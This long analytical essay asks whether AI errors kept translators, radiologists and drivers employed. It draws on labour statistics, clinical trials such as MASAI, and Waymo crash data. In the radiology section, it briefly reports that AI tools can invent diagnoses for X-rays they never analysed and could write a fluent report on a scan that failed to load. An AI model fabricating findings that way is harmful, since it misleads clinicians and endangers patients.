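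The bureau's first forecast was much too low. It projected 51,000 jobs in 2016, but there were 68,200. The 2010 forecast was too high. It projected 83,000 jobs by 2020, but the bureau's estimate for 2023, as reported by Slator, was only 78,300, and the number has fallen since. The forecast for 2026 will probably miss as well, because the profession was 6,400 jobs short of it in 2025. The projected growth rate fell from 42% to 2%, although the bureau's sentence about what computers cannot do hardly changed. By then, the bureau no longer treated poor machine quality as a reason to expect many new jobs.

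It attributed the growth mainly to trade, immigration and demand for sign language. These factors help explain why the early forecasts were too low, and they have little to do with how many mistakes machines make.

Some accounts were still reassuring in 2023. That year the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Not lost in translation*, a working paper that studied online job advertisements from ten countries between 2015 and 2019. It described "persisting low levels of accuracy and quality" in machine translation, but presented this as a danger to society rather than a guarantee of work for translators. Lightcast, the company that supplied the data, was less cautious. In its *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), its economist Layla O'Kane said, "Translators aren't being replaced by AI, they're using it to get more done." The data ended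 three years before ChatGPT was released, and job advertisements reveal little about freelancers, who find work through agencies and regular clients.

A radio story carried by Michigan Public in June 2024 reported that the expected "massacre" of translators' jobs had not happened. Bridget Hylak of the American Translators Association said the industry had been speculating about replacement since Google Translate appeared in 2006. The story also said that machine translation between major languages had been "really good" for quite a while. If so, something other than poor machine translation was keeping many translators employed.

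### Jobs that never appeared

Official figures show that the number of US interpreters and translators rose by about 9% a year between 2006 and 2010 and by about 2% a year from 2010 to 2023. It then fell by 4,400 in two years. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) also dates the slowdown to about 2010, when Google Translate became popular.

Pay has fallen relative to other work since about the same time. The median interpreter or translator earned 28% more than the median American worker in 2010, 25% more in 2016 and 18% more in 2025. The 2025 figure, $60,170, excludes the self-employed, who hold 28% of the jobs and are probably the most exposed.

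A slowdown that began when Google Translate spread could have had another cause, such as the aftermath of the financial crisis. To test this, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared 695 local labour markets across the United States. They measured how interest in Google Translate grew in each one after Google released it as a mobile app in 2010. Where interest grew more, the number of translators grew more slowly or fell.

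Places that use more machine translation may differ in other ways, so Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used an instrumental variable. This is an outside influence that changes use of the software but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. If jobs also suffer where that influence raised use of the software, the software is the likely cause. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where machine translation should make no difference, to check that the effect disappears. The result held under both methods.

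Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a slight rise in machine translation use reduces the growth of translator jobs by 0.71%. Frey's *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* estimates a nationwide loss of about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023. The official count rose by about 20,000 over those years. Together, these figures suggest that employment would have grown more than twice as much without machine translation. Most of the loss was jobs that were never created, which is easy to miss if you look only for dismissals.

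Demand for language skills also weakened in other occupations. Employers in areas that used more machine translation posted fewer job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The decline was smaller in IT and engineering, which Frey attributes to more complex conversations in those jobs.

Bureau Works, which sells translation software, objects that online searches for Google Translate come from ordinary people reading web pages, while large companies buy translation through long-term contracts. The criticism is fair, but a measure that only loosely tracks what businesses do would normally make an effect look smaller, unless something else drove both the searches and the job losses. The instrument and placebo tests address that possibility. I find a different weakness more serious.

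The national total of 28,000 is less certain than the local pattern. Translators can work for clients anywhere, so some of the work that disappeared in one city may have moved to another.

Translators were already losing work in 2010, which counts against the idea that poor quality protected the profession. That year, Google Translate still relied on statistical matching of phrases and made many obvious mistakes, and the bureau was right that computers could not match human translators.

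### Did better machines take more?

Quality did make some difference to the demand for translators. In 2016 and 2017 Google moved its translation service to neural networks, some languages before others, which made the output much better. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* used this as a natural experiment on a large freelancing website. The number of translation jobs fell considerably for the languages the new system covered, and standardised work fell more than creative work.

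This is close to a test of what would have happened if machine translation had made fewer errors. If translators lost jobs when it improved, its earlier errors must have been protecting those jobs. The protection was partial and ended within a few years.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers studies with similar findings. In one, translators' earnings on a freelance site fell after Google Translate improved. Their prices hardly changed, so the loss came mainly from fewer commissions. The losses were larger for routine work than for complex work. Another study, of the freelance site Upwork, found signs that highly rated freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI lost out too, although the effect was not always statistically significant. Freelance sites are a small part of the labour market, and their short contracts are unusually easy to cancel.

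### Buyers who accepted worse translations

A customer does not always need a good translation. *Limitations of Computers as Translation Tools*, by a later sceptic, separates translations for experts who only want the gist, and can discount the errors, from "full-dress" translations for everyone else. An engineer checking fifty Japanese patents for relevance can put up with clumsy sentences, then order proper translations of only the patents that matter.

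Much machine translation did not replace anyone, because nobody would have paid a person to translate text such as hotel reviews. This is one reason the machines' share of all translated text can be huge while the number of translators falls only slightly. The US translation industry also grew, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, according to Frey.

Where customers did want accuracy, agencies increasingly bought it through post-editing, in which translators correct machine output. Errors in that output can lower a translator's hourly pay. In a hypothetical case, a translator who produces 500 words an hour at 10 cents a word earns $50 an hour. An agency then offers 5 cents a word for post-editing. If the machine output is clean, the translator may get through 1,000 words an hour and still earn $50. If it is poor and the translator manages only 700, the hourly pay drops to $35.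 The agency pays 5 cents a word either way, so the translator bears the cost of the extra checking and the agency has little reason to worry about the error rate.

The same work also needs fewer people when translators correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. At 700 words an hour instead of 500, five translators can do the work of seven. In ALPAC's time this arrangement failed because correcting the output took as long as translating. For it to work, correcting had to become faster than translating, but the machine did not have to become as good as a translator.

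*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes translation platforms imposing poorly paid post-editing on translators without negotiation, and anecdotal reports of people leaving the industry. Subtitling is one of the areas most affected, and some people there now complain of a talent shortage. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of translators, found that clients treat the machine's version as mostly complete and the translator's part as "fixing" it. The translators in the study found uses for AI tools but lost control over when to use them.

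Some translators refuse to polish machine output. Feedbagel's *AI Translation Tools Disrupt Human Translators' Livelihoods as Work Dries Up*, a digest of a news report, describes Timothy McKeon, who lost about 70% of his income when work for EU institutions dried up. The jobs now on offer are polishing jobs, and he turns them down on principle. An official count would still include him as a translator if he kept taking the occasional commission.

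### Where accuracy still matters

It is hard to measure with a single number how close machines now come to a qualified translator. *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)*, a 2025 paper, compares quality and cost for legal and news texts in three language pairs and reaches the conclusion in its title. Human ratings also depend on what the judges see. A sentence can look faultless alone but contradict the previous page, and only a judge who reads the original will catch the fluent mistakes that worried Bar-Hillel. The bureau's statement that computers cannot match people "in most cases" is weak evidence, because it has barely changed over several generations of technology.

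Court interpreters have some of the clearest protection. Most US states require them to be certified, and a more accurate machine would not remove that requirement. The rule exists largely because mistakes in court can do serious harm, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the law from the effect of errors. In its 2010–20 outlook, the bureau expected plentiful work in both law and health care because everyone involved critically needs to understand what is being said. Hospitals now provide 7% of the occupation's jobs, at a median salary of $63,000, slightly above the median for the whole occupation.

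Live interpreters have another protection, because nobody can correct a machine's sentence before a patient hears it. Post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft before anyone reads it, cut the cost of written translation. A machine that interprets live speech has to be reliable enough to work without that correction. Sign language interpreters also benefit from the growth of video relay services, which let deaf people make calls through an interpreter. Because the official figures combine interpreters with translators, growth in interpreting may obscure a steeper fall in written translation.

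Literary translation fits the reliability argument well, since readers pay for the quality of the prose, and the freelance evidence shows creative work holding up better than standardised work. But literary translation has never employed many people, and the bureau was already warning of competition for its few openings in 2010. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes a similar split across the whole market, with continuing demand for excellent translators at the expensive end and a threat to the cheaper work below it. Translators who made a living from manuals and routine business documents could not necessarily move into the expensive work, because there was much less of it.

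## Did AI's mistakes keep radiologists in work?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, mammograms and other scans. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. In *Premature Autopsy*, Wachter quotes him comparing a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

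Some of the people who disagreed said the software made too many mistakes, and others said radiologists do much more than read scans. Both groups expected radiologists to keep their jobs, and they did, so the number of jobs doesn't show which group's reason was right.

### Errors or breadth?

Gans, who was at the 2016 talk, separates Hinton's prediction about how well machines would read images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice follows from the prediction only if reading images is most of the job and the number of scans stays about the same. US radiologists often train for five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have qualified at about the time Hinton expected machines to read images better than radiologists.

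Other experts made similar forecasts that year. Langlotz (2019) lists several in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, including one in the New England Journal of Medicine that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work. Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, predicted that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants.

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who also advised AI companies and held stock options in some of them, concluded in reply that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." His main argument was that radiology covers too many diseases. One catalogue of radiology diagnoses lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and findings, while researchers were testing AI on one disease or a handful. Langlotz wrote that AI could recognize common diseases but was a long way from recognizing rare ones. He was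 also concerned about errors, because regulators had cleared the new tools on results from a small number of hospitals.

The argument about rare diseases is partly about errors. If a hospital has replaced its radiologist with a program designed to find only pneumonia, a patient's sickle cell disease can go undiagnosed even when the program works as designed.

Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith based their argument almost entirely on AI's errors. In a 2021 article for Quartz, they cited a survey which found that only 33% of US radiologists used any AI in 2020, and about 11% used it to interpret images. Among the users, 94% said that it performed inconsistently. Funk and Smith concluded that uptake was slow because AI performed poorly. They also tested general image-recognition programs on a picture of a wagon. One classified it as a business with 98% confidence. Another classified it as a badminton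 racket, and then as a cigar cutter when the wagon was red.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The survey found that only 5.7% of users thought AI "always" worked, but few people would say that of a colleague either. Users' complaints don't explain why other radiologists never bought the software. If a program trained on photographs of everyday objects fails on a wagon, we can't infer much about one trained on chest X-rays.

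Andrew Ng makes a better argument in the same article, by which time he was explaining why replacement was slow. His example was a program that matches radiologists on images from Stanford Hospital but does much worse at an older hospital down the street, where the machine is older and the technician takes the images slightly differently. A human radiologist could do fine at both hospitals.

Economists have mostly stressed the breadth of the job. David Autor of MIT says in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) that such forecasts underestimate how complex people's work is. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise surgeons, talk to patients and interpret findings in light of a patient's medical history. The economist Christoph Herpfer and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang make the same point in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*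 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

If AI's errors protect radiologists, their jobs become less secure each time the software improves. But if the breadth of the job protects them, better software puts only part of their work at risk.

### Ten years later

Hinton's five-year forecast ended in 2021 and his ten-year one in 2026. The figures below for radiologists and their training posts come from AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Its article *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* describes a Yale study, and it took the 2026 results from the national matching programme for new doctors. The later figure for AI use is an estimate from Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

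| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| Diagnostic radiology training posts | 1,129 (2022) | 1,239 (2026) |
| Share of those posts filled | 99.9% (2022) | 98.0% (2026) |
| Radiologists using any AI | 33% (2020) | 48% (2024) |

Other counts of radiologists differ. The American College of Radiology reports growth of 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, and Herpfer puts it at about 10% over the past decade. Either way, the number of radiologists grew during the period when Hinton expected machines to overtake them.

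Employers want more radiologists than they can find. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. About a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. A different survey, in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, found an average of $609,684, up 6.6%, while pay for all doctors rose 2%.

Hospitals ignored the advice to stop training radiologists. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that they offered 1,478 diagnostic and interventional posts in 2026, 5% more than the year before, but that there were fewer applicants. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of replacement will put medical students off, in which case forecasts like Hinton's will have made the shortage worse.

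AI did spread, but as an assistant. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has more than 250 AI models across its departments, and its radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to over 400. One of its radiologists, Theodora Potretzke, helped design a program that measures kidneys and saves 15 to 30 minutes per examination. She is happy to hand over the measuring but not the interpretation. In a 2026 survey, about 47% of 215 breast imaging specialists had adopted software for detecting cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*.

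Hinton's forecast was wrong about jobs but partly right about what machines could do, and on narrow questions it came true early. In 2017 a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he added that he had misjudged demand, because cheaper readings lead doctors to order more scans. He had also misunderstood the job, because he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't particularly like people and spent all day interpreting scans.

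Neither explanation is about AI's errors. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones. But when the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know for sure.

### Software that found no more cancers

The strongest evidence that errors mattered comes from computer-aided detection, an older generation of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms for radiologists to check. In trials during the 1990s, radiologists with the software were more accurate than radiologists without it. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid $7 extra for each screening mammogram read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of US mammograms.

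The software did not work nearly as well in ordinary clinics. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. A review of many such studies found that the software led doctors to call more women back for further tests without detecting more cancers. A second human reader caught more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

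Part of the problem is that few women who attend screening have cancer. Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms and five of them have cancer. A program that catches four of the five and wrongly marks 10% of the healthy women will flag about 104 women, of whom about 100 are healthy. Investigating every mark takes time, but a radiologist who keeps seeing false alarms may start to dismiss the marks, which is one of Langlotz's suggested explanations for the failure. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), Langlotz said that detection tools can still slow radiologists down because somebody has to work out which findings are real.

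The software's misses also did harm. In a 2004 trial, 20 breast screening specialists read a set of mammograms with computer prompts, and a second group read the same films without them. The specialists with prompts found barely half of the cancers, while the others found 68%. The gap was widest for the cancers the software had missed, as if many readers took the absence of a prompt to mean the film was clear. Bainbridge described this monitoring problem in industrial plants, and Knowable Magazine calls it "automation complacency".

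The software's errors prevented it from saving labour, and a hospital that replaced a second reader with it would have found fewer cancers. But it was always an assistive tool, so its failure is better evidence of how people and machines work together than of how accurate a machine would be alone.

### Accuracy that did not travel

Newer programs learned from far more images, but they have often done worse outside the hospital that supplied those images. Mousa reports that accuracy fell by as much as 20 percentage points when researchers tested programs on data from other hospitals. A fall from 95% to 75% would mean five times as many mistakes. Differences in scanners and in how hospitals record data explain some of the drop.

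Developers seldom discover these mistakes in advance. Of the programs from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. The training images are also unusually easy, because developers tend to leave out scans that are blurry, dark or taken at an odd angle, and cases where experts disagree about the diagnosis. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the image.

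This is a good reason for a hospital to test a program on its own patients before using it, but a weaker reason to expect radiologists to keep the work for decades. The hospital can retrain the program on local images, and developers can collect data from more places. Both cost money, and under US rules a retrained program needs new approval.

The human baseline is uncertain too. Researchers found practically no correlation between 27 mammogram readers' accuracy on a standard test set and their accuracy with real patients. A study in which software beats radiologists on a test set may therefore not show how well either performs at work.

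Narrow coverage was probably a bigger obstacle to automation than a high error rate. Most programs answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib. About 60% of programs are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these conditions account for a minority of US scans. A radiologist would need dozens of programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and would still have to combine their answers into one report.

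### A machine that works alone

One way round these problems is to let a machine work alone only on the cases it handles well. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and no doctor has to look at the images. Eye specialists, not radiologists, would normally do this work, but it shows that US regulators will accept software that reads some medical images on its own.

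The FDA cleared IDx-DR in 2018 only for adults who had never been diagnosed with diabetic eye damage. The clinic must take two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, centred on the correct part of the retina. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the images, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

Software that rejects poor images can avoid a large share of its errors while leaving few patients for a specialist to see. In a hypothetical example, a clinic photographs 1,000 patients. The software misreads 2% of the 900 clear sets of images and 30% of the 100 poor ones, for a total of 48 errors. If it rejects the poor sets, 18 errors remain and its error rate falls from 4.8% to 2%, even though it reads images no better than before. A specialist then sees 100 patients instead of 1,000.

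The FDA let IDx-DR work alone even though it was far from perfect within its limits. In the trial that led to its approval, it caught about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others. If a diabetic would otherwise have had no eye examination that year, any disease would have gone undetected without it.

The manufacturer also compensates a clinic for harm caused by a wrong result, provided the clinic followed the rules on patients and image quality. It can afford to do this because those restrictions make the errors fairly predictable. Most radiology would be harder to restrict in this way, since a scan of the abdomen can show hundreds of different things and the patient's doctor wants to know about all of them.

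### What else protected the jobs

Even a machine that never misread a scan would have left radiologists with work to do. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and reviewing requests for scans.

That figure is less reassuring than people often assume. If a perfect machine took over all the reading and nothing else changed, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100. The remaining work would have to grow by more than half to keep all 100 employed. The study also covered only hospital staff. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work from home, reading scans all day and almost never meeting a patient.

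Growth in demand did more to keep radiologists in work. Mousa describes hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and nobody lost their job. Because results came back sooner, doctors ordered scans they would once have done without, and the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

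Something similar may be happening with AI. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. AI tools that make scans quicker and cheaper contributed, but so did an ageing population and wider health insurance, which would have raised demand even without AI. The American College of Radiology expects CT use to grow by 25% by 2055, and the number of radiologists to grow by about 21% if they keep leaving the profession at the current rate.

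Rules also keep a doctor in the process. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA requires much less of software that assists a doctor than of software that works alone. Assistive software only has to match a tool already on the market, while makers of autonomous software must show that it will reject any scan it can't handle. In April 2026 the agency denied a petition to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, Radiology Business reported.

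Malpractice insurers are stricter still. Mousa quotes standard contract language that covers only readings reviewed by a licensed physician, and one insurer sells a clause labelled "Absolute AI Exclusion". Missed and mistaken diagnoses account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts. A fault in a widely used program could injure patients in hundreds of hospitals before anyone noticed, and an insurer might not survive the claims as it would those against one careless radiologist.

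Like the certification of court interpreters, these rules exist largely because mistakes are dangerous, so it's hard to count them as a cause separate from AI's mistakes. But they don't loosen automatically when software improves. Medicare's payment rule, for example, makes no exception for a program more accurate than the doctor.

I think AI remained an assistant for most of this period because of its errors and narrow coverage, and radiologists became more numerous and better paid because of demand. If software had matched radiologists on every kind of scan in 2020, I expect American hospitals would still have employed most of them for several years because of the payment rules and the growing number of scans. The hospitals would also have started pressing for the rules to change, as some already have for breast screening, where the software is now much better.

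### Half the readings in Sweden

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden shows how radiologists' work changes when software is accurate enough for one high-volume task. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly divided more than 105,000 women screened in 2021 and 2022 into two groups. One group had the usual two readers. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. These radiologists could also see the software's marks on the images.

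The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the other, and called back almost the same share of healthy women in both.

Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, therefore counted interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Many of these are cancers the screening missed.

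| Result | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the AI group would not have many more interval cancers, and they succeeded. The trial doesn't prove that the group had fewer, because, allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third lower to 18% higher.

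This result is very different from that of the older mammogram software, and it suggests that AI errors no longer prevent a programme like Sweden's from cutting radiologists' reading work by almost half. It doesn't show that software can work alone, since a radiologist still read every mammogram. The same approach wouldn't save much work in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and similar savings would require removing that only reader.

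The other route to replacing radiologists is a general AI model that can interpret any scan, which would deal with narrow coverage. In September 2025 researchers released Radiology's Last Exam, a test of 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, got 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 51%, overtaking the trainees. Companies have since released several stronger models, so these scores are a better guide to how fast AI is improving than to what it can do now.

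High scores on such tests can also mislead. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* mentions a Stanford finding that AI tools can invent diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed. Such a model might gain marks on an exam by guessing from the wording of the questions. In a hospital, it could write a fluent report on a scan that had failed to load, and a busy doctor would have little reason to doubt it.

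### The argument over Mitchell Katz

On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". He saw regulation as the obstacle. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that Katz wanted software to read breast scans first, with radiologists checking only those it flagged as abnormal. He asked the other hospital executives there whether they had any reason not to push to change New York's rules. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said it would be a game-changer.

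Unlike in the Swedish trial, no radiologist would see the mammograms that the software cleared under Katz's plan. The plan's safety depends on how many cancers the software misses. David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital group, said that for women not at high risk, only three in 10,000 negative results from the AI his hospitals use are wrong.

That sounds like more than three nines of reliability because cancer is so rare in screening. If 50 women in 10,000 have cancer, even a useless program that cleared everyone would be wrong only 50 times. Missing three of those 50 would mean catching 94% of the cancers, which would be excellent. But the three in 10,000 reported for Lubarsky's hospitals probably leaves out many cancers found later. In the Swedish trial, about 15 women in 10,000 in the AI group had an interval cancer within two years, even with a radiologist reading every mammogram.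 To compare the hospitals' figure with radiologists' results, we would need the radiologists' misses among the same women, counted over the same period.

Radiologists quickly objected. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that readings by AI alone "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, who once reported to Katz's deputy there, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. A commentary in AuntMinnie, *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, conceded that the economics might be compelling but argued that the plan would shift the risk to patients.

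Hu (2026), a radiology resident in Canada who has also worked for ten years as an AI engineer, expects human physicians to keep a "pivotal role" in health care for another 10 to 20 years. That forecast will be hard to grade, because a hospital with half as many radiologists could still call their role pivotal.

Both sides have a financial interest, since Katz and Scott want to cut a large and rising expense and the radiologists are defending some of the best-paid jobs in medicine. Suhail's warning about deaths seems overstated for low-risk mammograms after the Swedish results, but it is more plausible for the many kinds of scan for which nobody has run a comparable trial.

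Suhail did agree with the executives on one point, saying that hospitals are "happy to cut costs even if it means patient harm", provided they break no law. If he is right, radiologists can't count on the software's mistakes to protect their jobs, because some employers would accept those mistakes as soon as the law allowed it.

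## Did rare events on the road keep human drivers at the wheel?

Forecasts that people would keep driving mostly rested on events that are rare, hard to list in advance and sometimes fatal, such as a child running into the road. A driver may have one second to react, whereas a radiologist can put a puzzling scan aside and ask a colleague.

### Why driving looked safe from machines

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classed truck driving as a non-routine task, meaning one for which nobody can write down the rules for a computer to follow, and saw little chance of computers taking it over. Levy and Murnane explained why in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, using the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The driver has to judge gaps, speeds and other people's intentions all at once, and they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules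 that would reproduce this.

At first, events supported the sceptics. In March 2004 a US military research agency held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and the best covered only seven. But five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Its engineers never needed a complete set of rules, because software could learn much of the judgement from examples, as translation software did. Crossing traffic is now one of the things Waymo's cars do best. By Waymo's count, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections up to June 2026, compared with the roughly 404 that human drivers would have had.

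Shladover based his 2016 forecast in Scientific American on crash rates instead. He doubted that engineers could soon build software as safe as human drivers, or show that they had. An aircraft autopilot rarely deals with more than one or two other aircraft and has tens of seconds to act, yet checking software already made up half the cost of a new plane. A car must track dozens of objects and react within fractions of a second. Proving its safety by test driving would take hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of miles. Aircraft makers can also install spare copies of critical equipment, but that would make a family car too expensive.

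Shladover forecast that cars able to drive anywhere would arrive in 2075. He expected more limited systems within ten years, including garages where cars park themselves and slow shuttles on university campuses. The most widespread would be private cars that drive themselves on mapped freeways in fair weather.

Those ten years ended in June 2026, and the general forecast was right. But the main product, a taxi in ordinary city traffic, was not on his list. A taxi company can spread the cost of expensive sensors over thousands of rides, which removes one of his obstacles. Freeway service came later and had setbacks. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 before gradually returning from the end of July.

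Rodney Brooks gave more forecast dates than anyone else. His reasons in 2018 were only partly about errors; he also expected companies to need marked stops and cheaper sensors. The last column of this table counts services that use remote assistance.

| Forecast by Brooks, January 2018 | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 |
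| The same over a wider area in 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo was in 5 cities at the end of 2025, with cars used only as taxis |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 14 cities in September 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |

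The last forecast was that such a service would arrive in 2032 at the earliest. Brooks admitted that the San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had predicted, but objected that people were still helping the cars. He was wrong by eight years if a service with human help counts; otherwise, his forecast has not been proved wrong.

In 2022, alyssavance made the most extreme estimate of how reliable a machine had to be to match human drivers. About one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions, which would make people about 100,000 times more reliable than a very good AI model of the time. The gap seemed to explain why Google's self-driving project was still small after 13 years.

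Readers of the post pointed out that a driver makes many bad decisions and then corrects them. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is bad. If the driver corrects 99% of these in time, other road users avoid 99% of the rest, and 99% of the remaining collisions kill nobody, the result is one death in 10 billion decisions. A machine that gets one decision in 10,000 wrong could therefore be as safe as a person if it recovers equally well. Another reader added that people usually slow down when they see something ahead that they don't understand. A machine can do that too without knowing what the object is.

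### Promises that came due

The optimists had a worse record for most of this period. In 2012 Google's Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Carlos Ghosn, then chief executive of Nissan, promised automated cars by 2020. Tesla's Elon Musk said in 2016 that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis within about a year. Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions by executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none had come true, even late.

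Musk was still missing targets in 2025. According to Brooks, Musk said in October that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. In November he promised to double the fleet of about 30 cars, each with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* dates Tesla's first rides without such supervision to 2026.

These failures were good evidence against executives' dates but did little to support the forecast of 2075. Another company was succeeding, and a forecaster who watched only Tesla would have missed it.

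Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities after Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. By mid-2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to NetChoice, a technology industry group. Hubbard reports that California alone had 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

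Growth has been uneven, and rides in California fell by 3% between the second and third quarters. But robotaxis' share of the market is no longer trivial. The data company YipitData estimates that they took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*).

Driverless taxis also operate in China, where the search company Baidu reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. That count shows that the service runs without drivers, but it doesn't measure how often the cars crash.

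### Are Waymo's cars safer than people?

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. The company's figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone over that distance, compared with about 58 for human drivers, a 95% reduction. Crashes causing any injury are more common, so they give a steadier comparison between cities.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | People, injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
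|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same counties and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also adjusts the human figures for injury crashes upward, because about a third of those crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo counts all of its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

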